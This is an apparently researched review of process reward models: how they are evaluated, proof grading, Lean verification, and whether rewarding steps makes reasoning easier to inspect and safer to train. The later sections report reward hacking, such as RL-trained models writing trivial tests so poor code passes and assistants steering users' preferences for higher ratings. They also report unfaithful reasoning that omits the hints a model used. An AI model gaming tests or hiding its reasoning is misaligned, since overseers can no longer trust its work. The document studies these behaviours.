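*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts solutions that have correct answers but wrong reasoning by type of error. Some errors don't affect the final answer, as when a solution finds x = −5 instead of x = 5 but the question asks for |x|. In other solutions, the model applies a transformation without checking that its conditions hold, or uses an unsound method that happens to give the right number. In a miracle step, a confused derivation produces the correct value, such as x = 1003, with no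 justification. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) collects similar cases from olympiad problems.

The counts also depend on what annotators treat as an error. ProcessBench includes missing justifications that affect a solution's validity. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which labels answers and errors separately in solutions that involve physics, does not treat a plausible claim as an error just because the solution doesn't support it, but it does include false remarks, even ones that the solution later corrects or never uses. A solution that jumps to the right formula without deriving it could therefore contain an error by ProcessBench's standard but not by the other paper's.

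### Two tests that rank PRMs in opposite order

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives the clearest sign that answer accuracy and error-finding are different skills. They trained separate 7-billion-parameter PRMs on Monte Carlo labels, a language model's judgments and the human labels in PRM800K, then tested each one for both skills.

| Source of labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
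|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |

In the first three rows, the order on one test is the reverse of the order on the other, but the two columns don't deserve equal weight. Human labels lead Monte Carlo labels by 16.4 points on ProcessBench and trail by 1.0 point on best-of-8, and most of that point comes from one of the seven benchmarks, Minerva Math. Math-Shepherd's data came last on both tests. The experiment therefore shows that a large difference in error-finding barely shows up in best-of-8 accuracy, not that better error-finding makes a PRM worse at selection.

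These results fit the known weakness of Monte Carlo labels on hard problems. On GSM8K, the PRM trained on 860,000 solutions with Monte Carlo labels beat the one trained on human labels, with an F1 of 74.0 against 68.2. On Omni-MATH, however, it found the first error in only 12.1% of flawed solutions and wrongly rejected 45.6% of flawless ones. The PRM trained on human labels did much better on both olympiad sets, even though those labels covered only MATH problems.

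Step annotations are still hard to replace in newer work. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a new training method improved on an ordinary supervised PRM by 9.2% on ProcessBench, but the Qwen team's PRM, which had many more step labels, had the best overall result. A PRM trained on pseudo-labels had a very low F1.

Zhang and colleagues argue that best-of-N is a biased test of a PRM, partly because generators often reach correct answers through flawed steps, so a PRM can lose accuracy by rejecting these solutions. It loses accuracy this way only when the pool has no sound solution to choose instead. If half of the correct-answer solutions to a problem are flawed, and the flaws are independent, a pool with one correct answer has no sound solution half the time. With five correct answers, the chance is about 3%. The bias is therefore worst on problems where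 correct answers are rare, which are also the problems where a PRM could improve most on voting.

Most PRMs accept solutions that reach a correct answer through a wrong step, which inflates their best-of-N results. ProcessBench has 521 such solutions. Math-Shepherd's PRM located the first error in 14% of them, the PRM trained on PRM800K in 33%, and the Qwen team's improved PRMs in 56% and 66%. In the rest, the models either missed the error or put it in the wrong place.

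The third is that selecting by step scores can turn into judging the final answer. In four released PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's and Skywork's 7-billion-parameter models, the lowest score in a solution was on the final step more than 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the habit of tuning PRMs for best-of-N. A simpler explanation for PRMs with Monte Carlo labels is that the chance of recovering from a mistake shrinks as a solution nears its end, so the estimated value of a wrong solution should be lowest there. Either way, low scores at the end don't help someone find where the reasoning failed.

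### When a correct answer is good evidence

A result from January 2026 seems to conflict with these counts. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the answer and the reasoning almost never disagreed on MATH-500, but often did when the task was to judge which of two responses was better. Gemini 2.5 Pro combined a correct choice with a flawed critique 26.1% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 33.6%, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model 44.2%. In one example, the judge picks the better of two essays on the French Revolution and praises its structure, but calls both essays accurate even though the other contains historical errors.

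They attribute the difference to the number of possible answers. Suppose a model reasons soundly on a share s of problems and guesses at random among m answers on the rest. The share of its correct answers that are guesses is then

((1 − s)/m) / (s + (1 − s)/m).

Suppose a model reasons correctly on a fraction s = 0.6 of problems, always getting those right, and on the rest picks at random among the possible answers. The share of its correct answers that come from wrong reasoning is then 25% for a choice between two responses, 14% for a multiple-choice question with four options, and less than 0.1% for a whole-number answer between 0 and 999.

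This explains why pairwise judging is prone to the problem, but not why annotators found a wrong step in 18.8% of the MATH solutions that reached correct answers, since guessing is just as hard on MATH as on MATH-500. Older generators are an unlikely cause, because error rates on ProcessBench were similar across generators. The difference may come from how the solutions were judged. ProcessBench's experts looked for any error in any line. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each solution with a reference solution and decide whether the process was valid. A solution with a sound overall method and a slip along the way could therefore pass. Model judges also miss errors. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, o1-mini located 83.5% of the errors and GPT-4o located 54.4%.

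Both findings can therefore be true. A correct answer to an open-ended mathematics problem is strong evidence that the model didn't guess blindly, but weaker evidence that every line is right. The evidence that every line is right gets weaker as problems get harder, even when the answers are no easier to guess. For example, if an olympiad problem asks for the largest number with some property, a model could find it by trying small cases and then assert without proof that the pattern continues.

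Conversely, a wrong answer can follow mostly correct work. In *ConsensusBench*, Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026) collected the intermediate conclusions that several correct solutions to a problem shared, then checked how many of them appeared in new solutions. A correct solution contained more of them than a wrong one in about 77% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 63% for DeepSeek-V4-pro, where chance would give 50%. Some correct solutions will have missed the shared conclusions because they took another route.

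### Grading proofs

If the task is to prove a theorem, there is no short answer to vote on, and the proof is correct only if its steps are. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) notes that even when a proof problem has a final answer, getting it right is weak evidence that the proof is correct, because the argument may contain substantial errors. The paper identifies the lack of a reliable evaluator as a main obstacle to better proof-writing models.

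Several teams have since trained graders that read a whole proof and write an assessment. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), the grader lists the problems it finds, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic is sound but there are minor errors or omissions, or 0 if there is a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs on this scale to provide training data. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) includes a grading prompt with a scale from 0 to 7, a reference solution, a marking scheme and an instruction to accept other valid approaches. A grader can't rely on a reference solution or marking scheme when the theorem is new.

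A grader with three possible scores, like a judge choosing between two responses, can be right for the wrong reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) addresses this by rewarding the grader for the content of its assessment during reinforcement learning. A second model scores how well each assessment agrees with an expert's, so correctly guessing that a proof is wrong isn't enough.

The same system is deliberately pessimistic, grading each proof eight times and accepting it only if it passes every time. If each grading has a 25% chance of catching a subtle flaw, and the gradings are independent, the system will catch the flaw 90% of the time. It will also reject more sound proofs. A grader that wrongly rejects 5% of sound proofs in one grading would reject 34% of them in eight. On held-out proofs the system reached an F1 of 82.1, well above GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, so the tradeoff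 seems worthwhile there.

### Formal checking in Lean

A formal proof removes the need to estimate whether a step is valid. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs, with a large library of verified mathematics called Mathlib. A small core program, the kernel, checks that a proof follows from the definitions and results already proved. The kernel rejects a proof with even one invalid inference, however persuasive the rest is. In this sense Lean is an exact step verifier, and it needs neither labels nor a reference solution.

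The obstacle used to be translating ordinary proofs into formal ones. In October 2025, *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* still called automatic translation brittle and extremely challenging. A year later, AI systems were doing it on a large scale. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an internal model, with Lean proofs for some of them. The release had 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the formal mathematics blog Xena.

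Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. A complete formal proof would have exposed the mistake, because a step that depends on the wrong sign doesn't compile. A PRM should also catch a local slip like a sign error, but it would only have lowered a score, and someone would then have had to decide whether the score was low enough to investigate.

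Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. It looks right and Lean accepts it as a statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it would compile. A misstatement that happened to be true and easy to prove would be more dangerous because its proof would compile.

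OpenAI's release had Lean code for 290 theorems, but for about 38 of them the code didn't include the main theorem, and OpenAI hadn't said that it did. One manuscript's main result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the Lean code covers only a corollary from the paper. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, carries a notice that the kernel has checked the proofs but people still need to verify that the formal statements match the originals.

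Reading a statement is usually, but not always, far less work than reading its proof. In Axiom Math's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, the statement alone requires about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional cases, called the sporadic groups. The author thought the existence of the proof was by far the best evidence that the statement was right.

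## The argument that step-level rewards make reasoning easier to inspect and correct

Formal proofs cover only a small part of what people ask language models to do. For everything else, an overseer has the written steps and any scores attached to them. Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision makes those steps more useful because it encourages a model to follow reasoning that people endorse, which should be easier to interpret. They consider outcome supervision harder to scrutinise and less precise in conveying people's preferences. Uesato and colleagues had made a similar argument six months earlier. They argued that feedback on steps selects for steps that people understand, while feedback on results can favour strategies that are hard to understand, if those are the easiest way to score well.

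Neither paper sets the argument out formally, but it needs four premises:

1. A step score shows where a solution fails.
2. Knowing where a solution fails makes it easier to correct.
3. People can judge single steps, even in work they could not judge as a whole.
4. The written steps reflect the reasoning that produced the answer.

The last premise is necessary for someone who wants to know how a model arrives at its answers, but not for someone who only wants a correct solution.

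### Where a solution fails

A vote shows how many candidates share an answer but nothing about their steps. An ORM's score is more specific, but it is still one number for the whole solution. If a ten-step solution gets 0.15, the reader has reason to suspect an error but has to search all ten steps for it. If a PRM scores the first five steps above 0.9 and the sixth at 0.1, the reader can start at step 6. The scores also indicate how many of the opening steps were right, as Lightman and colleagues point out, so the reader can keep those steps.

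A rough calculation gives an idea of the time saved. Someone reading a 20-step solution from the top, with an error equally likely at any step, reads 10.5 steps on average before reaching it. Suppose a PRM flags the right step 66% of the time, which is how often the Qwen team's best PRM located the error in ProcessBench solutions with correct answers. A reader who looks at the flagged step first, and starts from the top only if that step turns out to be fine, reads fewer than five steps on average. (This ignores looking back at earlier lines to check the flagged one.)

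A PRM saves the reader work only when it flags a step. The reader can then confirm the error by examining that step and whatever it relies on. When every step scores high, the reader must either trust the PRM or read the whole solution.

A PRM can also provide this information without human step labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains one from outcome labels to detect the first error. The PRM's scores estimate whether the solution is correct so far, so the first low score marks the step where it went wrong. The advantage over voting therefore comes from having a score for each step, and step labels matter to the extent that they make those scores more accurate.

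### Correction once the location is known

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, separated finding a mistake from fixing it. They collected 2,186 solutions that PaLM 2, a Google model, had written for five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically or working out who holds which object after a series of swaps. Human annotators marked the first mistake in four of the tasks. A program did most of the marking in the fifth, which was to close sequences of brackets correctly. The same model then tried to repair its own solutions:

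1. Keep the steps before the first mistake.
2. Sample a new version of the wrong step at temperature 1, with up to eight attempts to get one that differs from the original.
3. Continue from the new step to the end at temperature 0.

The model received no explanation of what was wrong, so any benefit came from the error's location alone. As a control, the team also restarted solutions from random steps, because retrying fixes some answers by luck.

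| Task | Average steps | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers lost, true location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 5.4 | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 5.0 | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Bracket sequences | 24.5 | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

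Restarting at the true location of the mistake fixed between 1.7 and 3.5 times as many wrong answers as restarting at a random location. The ratio was highest for the bracket task, which has the longest solutions, so a random guess there is least likely to land on the mistake. But most wrong answers stayed wrong even when the restart used the true location.

The last column covers solutions that had reached the right answer despite a mistake. Some of them ended with a wrong answer after the model redid the faulty step. For word sorting, redoing faulty steps raises overall accuracy only if the model starts below about 68%. For shuffled objects, the break-even point is about 87%. These estimates are rough because each task had only 45 solutions with right answers (88 for brackets), so 11.1% is five solutions.

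The method depends on finding the mistake, and GPT-4, the best of the five models that Tyen and colleagues tested, located it correctly in 52.9% of solutions. They simulated mistake finders of different accuracy and estimated that, on most tasks, a finder must be right about 60% to 70% of the time for the method to correct more answers than it spoils. They also trained a small model to find mistakes and tested it on tasks it hadn't seen in training. It beat a much larger prompted model on four of the five tasks, but its accuracy was between 6% and 38%, well below that threshold.

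*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to locate the first wrong step in a student's work even when they could see a reference solution. They did markedly better with a corrected version of the student's own solution. Having the correction helped these models find the error, whereas the argument for step-level rewards depends on finding the error first and then correcting it.

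### Newer tests of step-guided revision

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tested whether models can find their own mistakes if they write one complete step at a time. Their method prompts the model for each step until it reaches an answer, then checks whether the answer is correct. If it isn't, the model identifies the first faulty step and starts again from just before it. They tested this on eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, using six sets of questions in mathematics, science and common sense.

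When an outside check identified the wrong answers, accuracy rose by 20% to 40% over an ordinary chain of thought. Part of that gain comes from extra attempts, because the system keeps trying until the check finds a right answer. The more informative result is that restarting from a prefix without errors succeeded two to four times as often as restarting from one that still contained the first mistake. This agrees with earlier results from PaLM 2, but Samanta and colleagues didn't assign the restart points at random, and problems on which a model can find its own mistake may also be easier to fix. The reference locations for the mistakes came from three other models, which agreed on the exact step only 51% of the time.

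Separate steps made the mistakes easier to find. When the reasoning came one step at a time, the models chose an error-free restart point in 60% to 80% of cases. When they had to quote the faulty passage from an ordinary chain of thought, they succeeded in 30% to 45% of cases, and they usually failed by picking a passage after the first mistake. This is good evidence that reasoning in distinct steps is easier to inspect, at least for a model. The improvement didn't require a PRM, since only the prompt changed.

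Without the outside check, the method did harm. Models that judged their own answers spoiled 10.9% of the ones that were initially right and fixed 6.2% of the ones that were initially wrong. Requiring all nine of nine checks to return "incorrect" before revising reduced these figures to 6.0% and 3.5%. Revision fixed more answers than it spoiled in nearly every round when the model had to return to its original answer if it couldn't find the error it had reported or ran out of attempts.

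Accurately telling a model whether its answer is right, but not where the error is, gives a smaller and less predictable benefit. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models were told only whether their first answer was right. Their accuracy was 1.1 points (DeepSeek-R1) to 7.4 points (GPT-4o) higher than when they reflected unaided, and the share of wrong answers they fixed varied by model.

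Knowing which step is wrong may also be less useful than knowing what type of error it contains. *MMErroR* (2026) gave models 200 questions with images, each with a line of reasoning that contained one error. Some prompts named the faulty step, and others named the type of error, such as misreading the image or applying the wrong knowledge.

| Model | Accuracy with the faulty reasoning alone | Points gained by naming the step | Points gained by naming the error type |
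|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 82.5% | +1.5 | +8.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | +1.5 | +9.0 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 81.5% | +1.5 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 80.0% | +2.5 | +4.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.0% | +1.5 | +2.5 |

For four of the models, naming the faulty step led to only 3 more correct answers out of 200, while naming the type of error led to between 5 and 18 more. Perhaps a strong model can find the faulty step itself once it knows what kind of mistake to look for. An ordinary PRM indicates which step is faulty but not the type of error, which was the more useful hint.

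A generative PRM, which writes out its check, can provide both. *GenPRM* (2025) tested one as a critic. The PRM commented on the steps it judged wrong in a solution, and the generator used those comments to revise the solution. The figures below are average accuracies for two generators on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Critic | No revision | One revision | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
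| The generator itself | 45.7% | 46.3% | 46.0% | 46.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 45.7% | 46.8% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| GenPRM-7B | 45.7% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 51.5% |

The DeepSeek model is the useful comparison because GenPRM started from that series of models and then trained on 23,000 problems with written step checks. The training accounts for a gain of 3.0 points after one revision and 4.3 after three. This is the most direct evidence here that a model trained to check steps helps another model correct them. The comparison doesn't include a vote, so it doesn't show whether using the same computation to generate more candidates would have produced a larger gain.

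*RefCritic* (2025) rewards a critic during training when its comments lead to better revised solutions. Two critics trained this way raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by 6.8% and 7.2% after one round. Because the reward depends on results, a critic can earn it with comments that help the generator but mean little to a person.

Good feedback doesn't guarantee a good revision either. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models don't fully incorporate outside feedback. It ruled out several explanations, including the model's confidence and the complexity of the reasoning, but couldn't identify the cause. Changing how the model sampled its revisions helped only modestly.

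### Whether people can judge the steps

Lightman and colleagues noted that when there is no answer key, judging steps takes people little more effort than judging whole solutions. When results are easy to measure, judging steps is harder. In Uesato and colleagues' example of computer chip layouts, a program can measure a layout's power consumption and area, but judging the individual design decisions requires detailed expert knowledge. They conclude that feedback on steps both requires and encourages human understanding, and they expect that people will need better training or help from AI systems to give such feedback on difficult work. The case for judging steps is therefore strongest when nobody can reliably measure the result.

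How well people judge steps depends on the material. Annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly about the simple tasks in Tyen and colleagues' dataset. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was at least 0.979 on all four tasks that people labelled. On grade-school mathematics, Uesato and colleagues removed about 20% of their annotations because some annotators disagreed with others too often and some problems were ambiguous. On olympiad problems, the first three expert annotators for ProcessBench agreed on fewer than half of the flawed solutions.

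Annotators of hard problems also had reference solutions for ProcessBench and final answers for PRM800K. Lightman and colleagues mixed 10 to 20 problems with known errors into each round of labelling, and removed labellers whose quality fell too far. An overseer can't do any of this for a problem that nobody has solved.

Splitting a solution into steps doesn't always make it easier to check. In the problem about Alice's and Bob's coloured balls, a reviewer who saw each step in isolation would approve all of them, including the faulty one.

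### Approval and correctness

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute make a more general objection. They consider a plan to have AI agents do safety research while people review it. They argue that human approval does not indicate correctness on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Training on approval makes work look right to reviewers, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

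Even a single round of review can raise the share of errors that are subtle. Suppose that 1,000 solutions include 100 with an obvious error and 20 with a subtle one, and that reviewers catch 95% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. Review removes 99 flawed solutions and leaves 21, of which 16 have subtle errors. The work is much better, but the share of errors that are subtle has risen from 17% to 76%. A second review by people with the same blind spots would catch few of the remaining subtle errors.

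Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers aren't used to looking for, and that some arguments may rely on concepts people can't follow. Breaking the work into smaller parts helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Some parts will still need judgment, such as deciding how far one experiment's result applies to a model's behaviour elsewhere. The parts may also share assumptions, in which case a reviewer who treats their findings as independent will be too confident in the conclusion.

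The objection is weaker for mathematics. Bowkis and colleagues class proving a result as a "crisp" task, one with clear criteria on which experts reliably agree. Someone who finds a subtle mistake in a proof can demonstrate it to everyone else's satisfaction. But models write convincing false proofs, and the disagreement over olympiad solutions suggests that even skilled readers need time and help to catch them. Reviewers may never find out which steps they should have rejected in the looser reasoning of a policy memo or a safety assessment.

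### From easy problems to hard ones

One possible reply is that people could label steps only in easy problems, where their judgment is reliable, and use those labels to train a scorer that also works on harder ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* tested this on MATH, which has five difficulty levels. The generator and the scorer were versions of Llemma, an open model for mathematics, and both received solutions and labels only for levels 1 to 3. The scorer learned from the human step labels in PRM800K and from final-answer labels. It then chose among 1,024 candidate solutions for each test problem from levels 4 and 5.

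| Generator | Scorer | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 7 billion | 19.2% | 24.1% | 19.9% |
| 7 billion | 34 billion | 19.2% | 27.8% | 26.0% |
| 34 billion | 7 billion | 26.4% | 30.7% | 24.4% |
| 34 billion | 34 billion | 26.4% | 32.6% | 27.0% |

A weighted vote beat a plain vote in every row. With the larger generator and scorer, its lead was 6.2 points on the hard problems and 5.9 on the easy ones, so the scorer remained just as useful beyond its training levels. A 7-billion-parameter scorer also improved the choices made from a 34-billion-parameter generator's work, which is encouraging for supervising a model with a weaker one. But the smaller scorer wasn't reliable enough to choose alone, since best-of-N did worse than the plain vote with that pairing.

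The result only partly supports the reply, because the study graded the scorer by the final answers it selected, not by how accurately it judged the steps of hard solutions. The Qwen team's results on ProcessBench showed that ORMs and PRMs with similar selection accuracy can differ greatly at finding errors, so better final answers are weak evidence that a scorer judges steps accurately.

Step labels may not be necessary for this kind of transfer. In the same study, an ORM trained on introductory programming problems, without step labels, chose among programs written by a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model. On harder, interview-level problems, the share of fully correct programs rose from 3.3% with one sample to 10.7% when the ORM chose among 16. On mathematics, the scorer trained with both step and outcome labels did better than one trained with either kind alone, so step labels helped,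 but they don't explain the whole effect.

The gap between level 3 and level 5 problems in a high-school competition is also small compared with the gap between work that people can check and work they can't. Llemma had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, probably including many hard problems. And the researchers could tell that the scorer worked on levels 4 and 5 because they had the answers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure transfer directly on a task whose results nobody can evaluate. An overseer would need either a theory that predicts when transfer will hold or a better way to judge the hard task, which the scorer was meant to provide.

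### Scores without human judgment

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the idea that people have endorsed the reasoning. This is true of a PRM trained on PRM800K, within the limits of its human labellers, but not of one trained on Monte Carlo labels, which record how often a model reaches the right answer from a given step. Nobody has read those steps, so a high score means that the solution is likely to reach the right answer, though its reasoning may be strange or wrong.

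Such a PRM can still help to locate errors if it tracks changes in the chance of success. GenPRM's labels use a ratio that its developers call relative progress. If MC(t) is the share of completions that succeed after step t, the label is

y_t = 1 if MC(t) / MC(t − 1) ≥ 0.8, and 0 otherwise.

In the example of the car that travels at two speeds, all eight completions succeeded after step 1, and five of eight succeeded after the mistaken average in step 2. The ratio of the second success rate to the first is 0.625, so step 2 gets the label 0, but the usual hard label would have been 1. GenPRM-7B's F1 on ProcessBench was 75.2 with these labels, compared with 73.2 with hard labels. The rule detects steps that make success less likely, but not false remarks that the model later ignores, which a human reader would also want to know about.

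Some developers therefore add direct judgments of the steps. GenPRM's developers also had a language model judge each step, and discarded about 51% of the data because the two kinds of label disagreed. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) has a model reread each step along with the reasoning that follows. If the later reasoning corrects a flaw in the step, the model must label the step incorrect, even if the final answer is correct. Gadetsky and colleagues describe their unsupervised method as distilling a language model's ability to evaluate solutions into a PRM.

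In these systems, a model endorses the steps. That may be good enough for finding errors, and a test set with human labels can show how often the PRM agrees with people. But whether step scores favour reasoning people understand depends on how closely the judging model's standards match theirs, and the match is least certain on problems too hard for people to label.

### Written steps and the reasoning behind them

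Uesato and colleagues caution that a model's written steps don't necessarily represent its internal reasoning, most of which happens in the activations, the numbers that the network computes between its input and output. They consider this caution especially important in domains where a model might deceive. Researchers call the match between written steps and internal reasoning "faithfulness". It can fail because the answer doesn't depend on the steps, or because it depends on something the steps leave out.

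There is good evidence that answers often depend on the steps. Wei and colleagues found that a chain of thought written after the answer worked about as well as no chain of thought. When Tyen and colleagues replaced a single wrong step, between 18% and 44% of wrong answers became right, roughly double what random restarts achieved on most tasks. If answers didn't depend on the steps, the position of the change would hardly matter. But the dependence isn't complete. More than half of the correct answers to Omni-MATH problems in ProcessBench came with a wrong step, so in those solutions either the mistake didn't affect the answer or the model recovered from it in a way the text may not show.

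Omissions are harder to detect because the researcher has to know what influenced the answer. One way to know is to add the influence deliberately. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In the other cases, a PRM would have been scoring a plausible argument for the chosen option with no mention of the hint. These models are well over a year old, and the figures may be different for current ones.

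A common reply is that a hint is a special case, since a model can use one without any working. On a long calculation, the model may be unable to reach the answer without writing down intermediate results and reading them back, in which case the text has to contain much of the real reasoning. Two findings support this: written steps helped while a row of dots did not, and Samanta and colleagues' models succeeded more often when they restarted from error-free steps.

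Written steps are more likely to matter on hard problems, but difficulty doesn't guarantee that they do. If the answer to a hard question has leaked, a model can use it instead of working through the problem. Fewer problems also need written working as models improve, because stronger models can do more of the calculation internally. Even necessary steps can leave out a motive, such as why the model chose one approach over another.

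How much this matters depends on what the overseer wants to trust. Someone who has checked every step of a proof, or has had Lean check it, can rely on the theorem even if the model guessed the result and worked backwards. An accurate PRM is therefore useful for checking derivations whether or not the steps are faithful.

Checking a model's written steps does not establish that the model can be trusted on work nobody will check. Suppose a model solves 100 engineering problems using an answer key left in its files by mistake, and writes a sound derivation for each. A reviewer who checks every line will correctly approve all 100 solutions. On the next problem, the key contains an error, and the model writes the most convincing derivation it can for the wrong answer. The reviewer had no warning of this, because the earlier derivations were correct and none of them showed that the model relied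 on the key.

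## The argument that rewarding steps gives safer incentives than rewarding outcomes

Checking a model's steps can catch bad work after the model has produced it, and Lightman and colleagues argue that rewarding good steps can also help prevent it. They call process supervision inherently safer than outcome supervision because it rewards good reasoning directly. A model rewarded for outcomes may learn to exploit the reward and become misaligned, pursuing goals its developers didn't intend.

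The claim that rewarding steps gives safer incentives is about training, but the experiments in "Let's Verify Step by Step" used the PRM only to select among sampled solutions. The paper describes reinforcement learning on the PRM's scores as a natural next step and deliberately leaves it out. Its results show that a PRM can be a good selector, but they give little evidence about what a model learns when PRM scores are its reward.

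Training puts far more pressure on a scorer than selection does. Suppose a generator writes a certain misleading solution once in 10,000 attempts, and the scorer gives it 1 and every other solution 0. With best-of-100, the misleading solution turns up in about 1% of pools, and the generator is no more likely to write it next time. Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. A common version maximises the average reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. Its ideal result is

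π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) · exp(r(y) / β),

where π(y) is the probability of solution y and r(y) is its reward. With β = 0.1, the misleading solution's share rises from 0.01% to 69%.

### Rewards for later effects

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made the incentive argument in Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), which places AI systems on a range from process-based to outcome-based. Process-based systems split a task into parts that people understand and get feedback on each part. Developers optimise outcome-based systems as a whole for good final results. People already rely on process where they can't test results in advance. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold.

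The safety argument for rewarding steps is that measures of results are imperfect, because results can seem good without being good. More capable systems are better at finding whatever raises the measure, and corrupting a sensor or an institution may be easier than doing the job. If a system is instead rewarded for steps that people judged sensible beforehand, corrupting a later measurement doesn't increase its reward.

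Uesato and colleagues call such corruption of feedback tampering, and give the example of an assistant whose developers optimise it for total user satisfaction. The assistant may steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Some invented ratings out of 10, over ten weeks, show the incentive:

| Behaviour | Week 1 | Each later week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends what suits the user now | 7 | 7 | 70 |
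| Steers the user towards easily satisfied tastes | 5 | 9 | 86 |

Training on the total favours steering. Suppose instead that the user judges each recommendation separately, and that judgment is the only reward for making it. The steering recommendation then earns 5 and the alternative 7, so training discourages steering. The higher ratings in later weeks count only towards the later recommendations. This removes the reward for influencing the user's preferences but, as Uesato and colleagues point out, doesn't stop the assistant from influencing them.

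The second scheme needs a judge that does not base a step's score on what happened afterwards, and training that does not pass later rewards back to earlier steps. Scoring every step is not enough. The first scheme also had a rating every week, and it failed because training added the later ratings to the credit for the first recommendation. Even with both conditions met, step feedback would also have reinforced the steering recommendation if it had pleased the user at once and earned an 8.

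Uesato and colleagues argue that keeping the outcome measure and penalising tampering works only for tampering that someone can detect. It is hard to tell whether a system has changed its users' preferences, and decisions that look harmless one at a time can add up to a large effect.

Outcome rewards may also encourage smaller kinds of dishonesty. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that models take shortcuts on science questions because training rewards matching the final answer. Under that reward, guessing an answer and checking that it fits is always better than giving up, and a derivation gets no more reward than a lucky search. The paper recommends penalising the process as well, but notes that testing this conjecture would require a controlled training experiment.

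### An experimental test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested the argument at Google DeepMind. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In state s_i, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a with the highest value of

r(s_i, a) + E[Σ_{j>i} γ^(j−i) r(s_j, a_j)],

which is the immediate reward plus the expected later rewards, discounted by γ. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

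r_I(s_i, a) + r_A(s_i, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's approval, a forecast of how useful the action will be. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer expects their steps to help. Farquhar and colleagues prove, for a simplified causal model, that the MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does still have an incentive to influence the overseer's opinion of the current action.

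A step here ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. It can therefore be much larger than the steps a PRM scores, and might contain a whole chain of thought.

The experiments covered three artificial settings in which an early action can corrupt a later reward. Both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether they passed later rewards back to earlier actions.

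A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then poor programs that passed them. It earned a high measured reward but did poorly on separate, thorough tests. Training with MONA produced a lower measured reward but better programs. The researchers had prompted the model to begin as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it, which makes the setting less natural.

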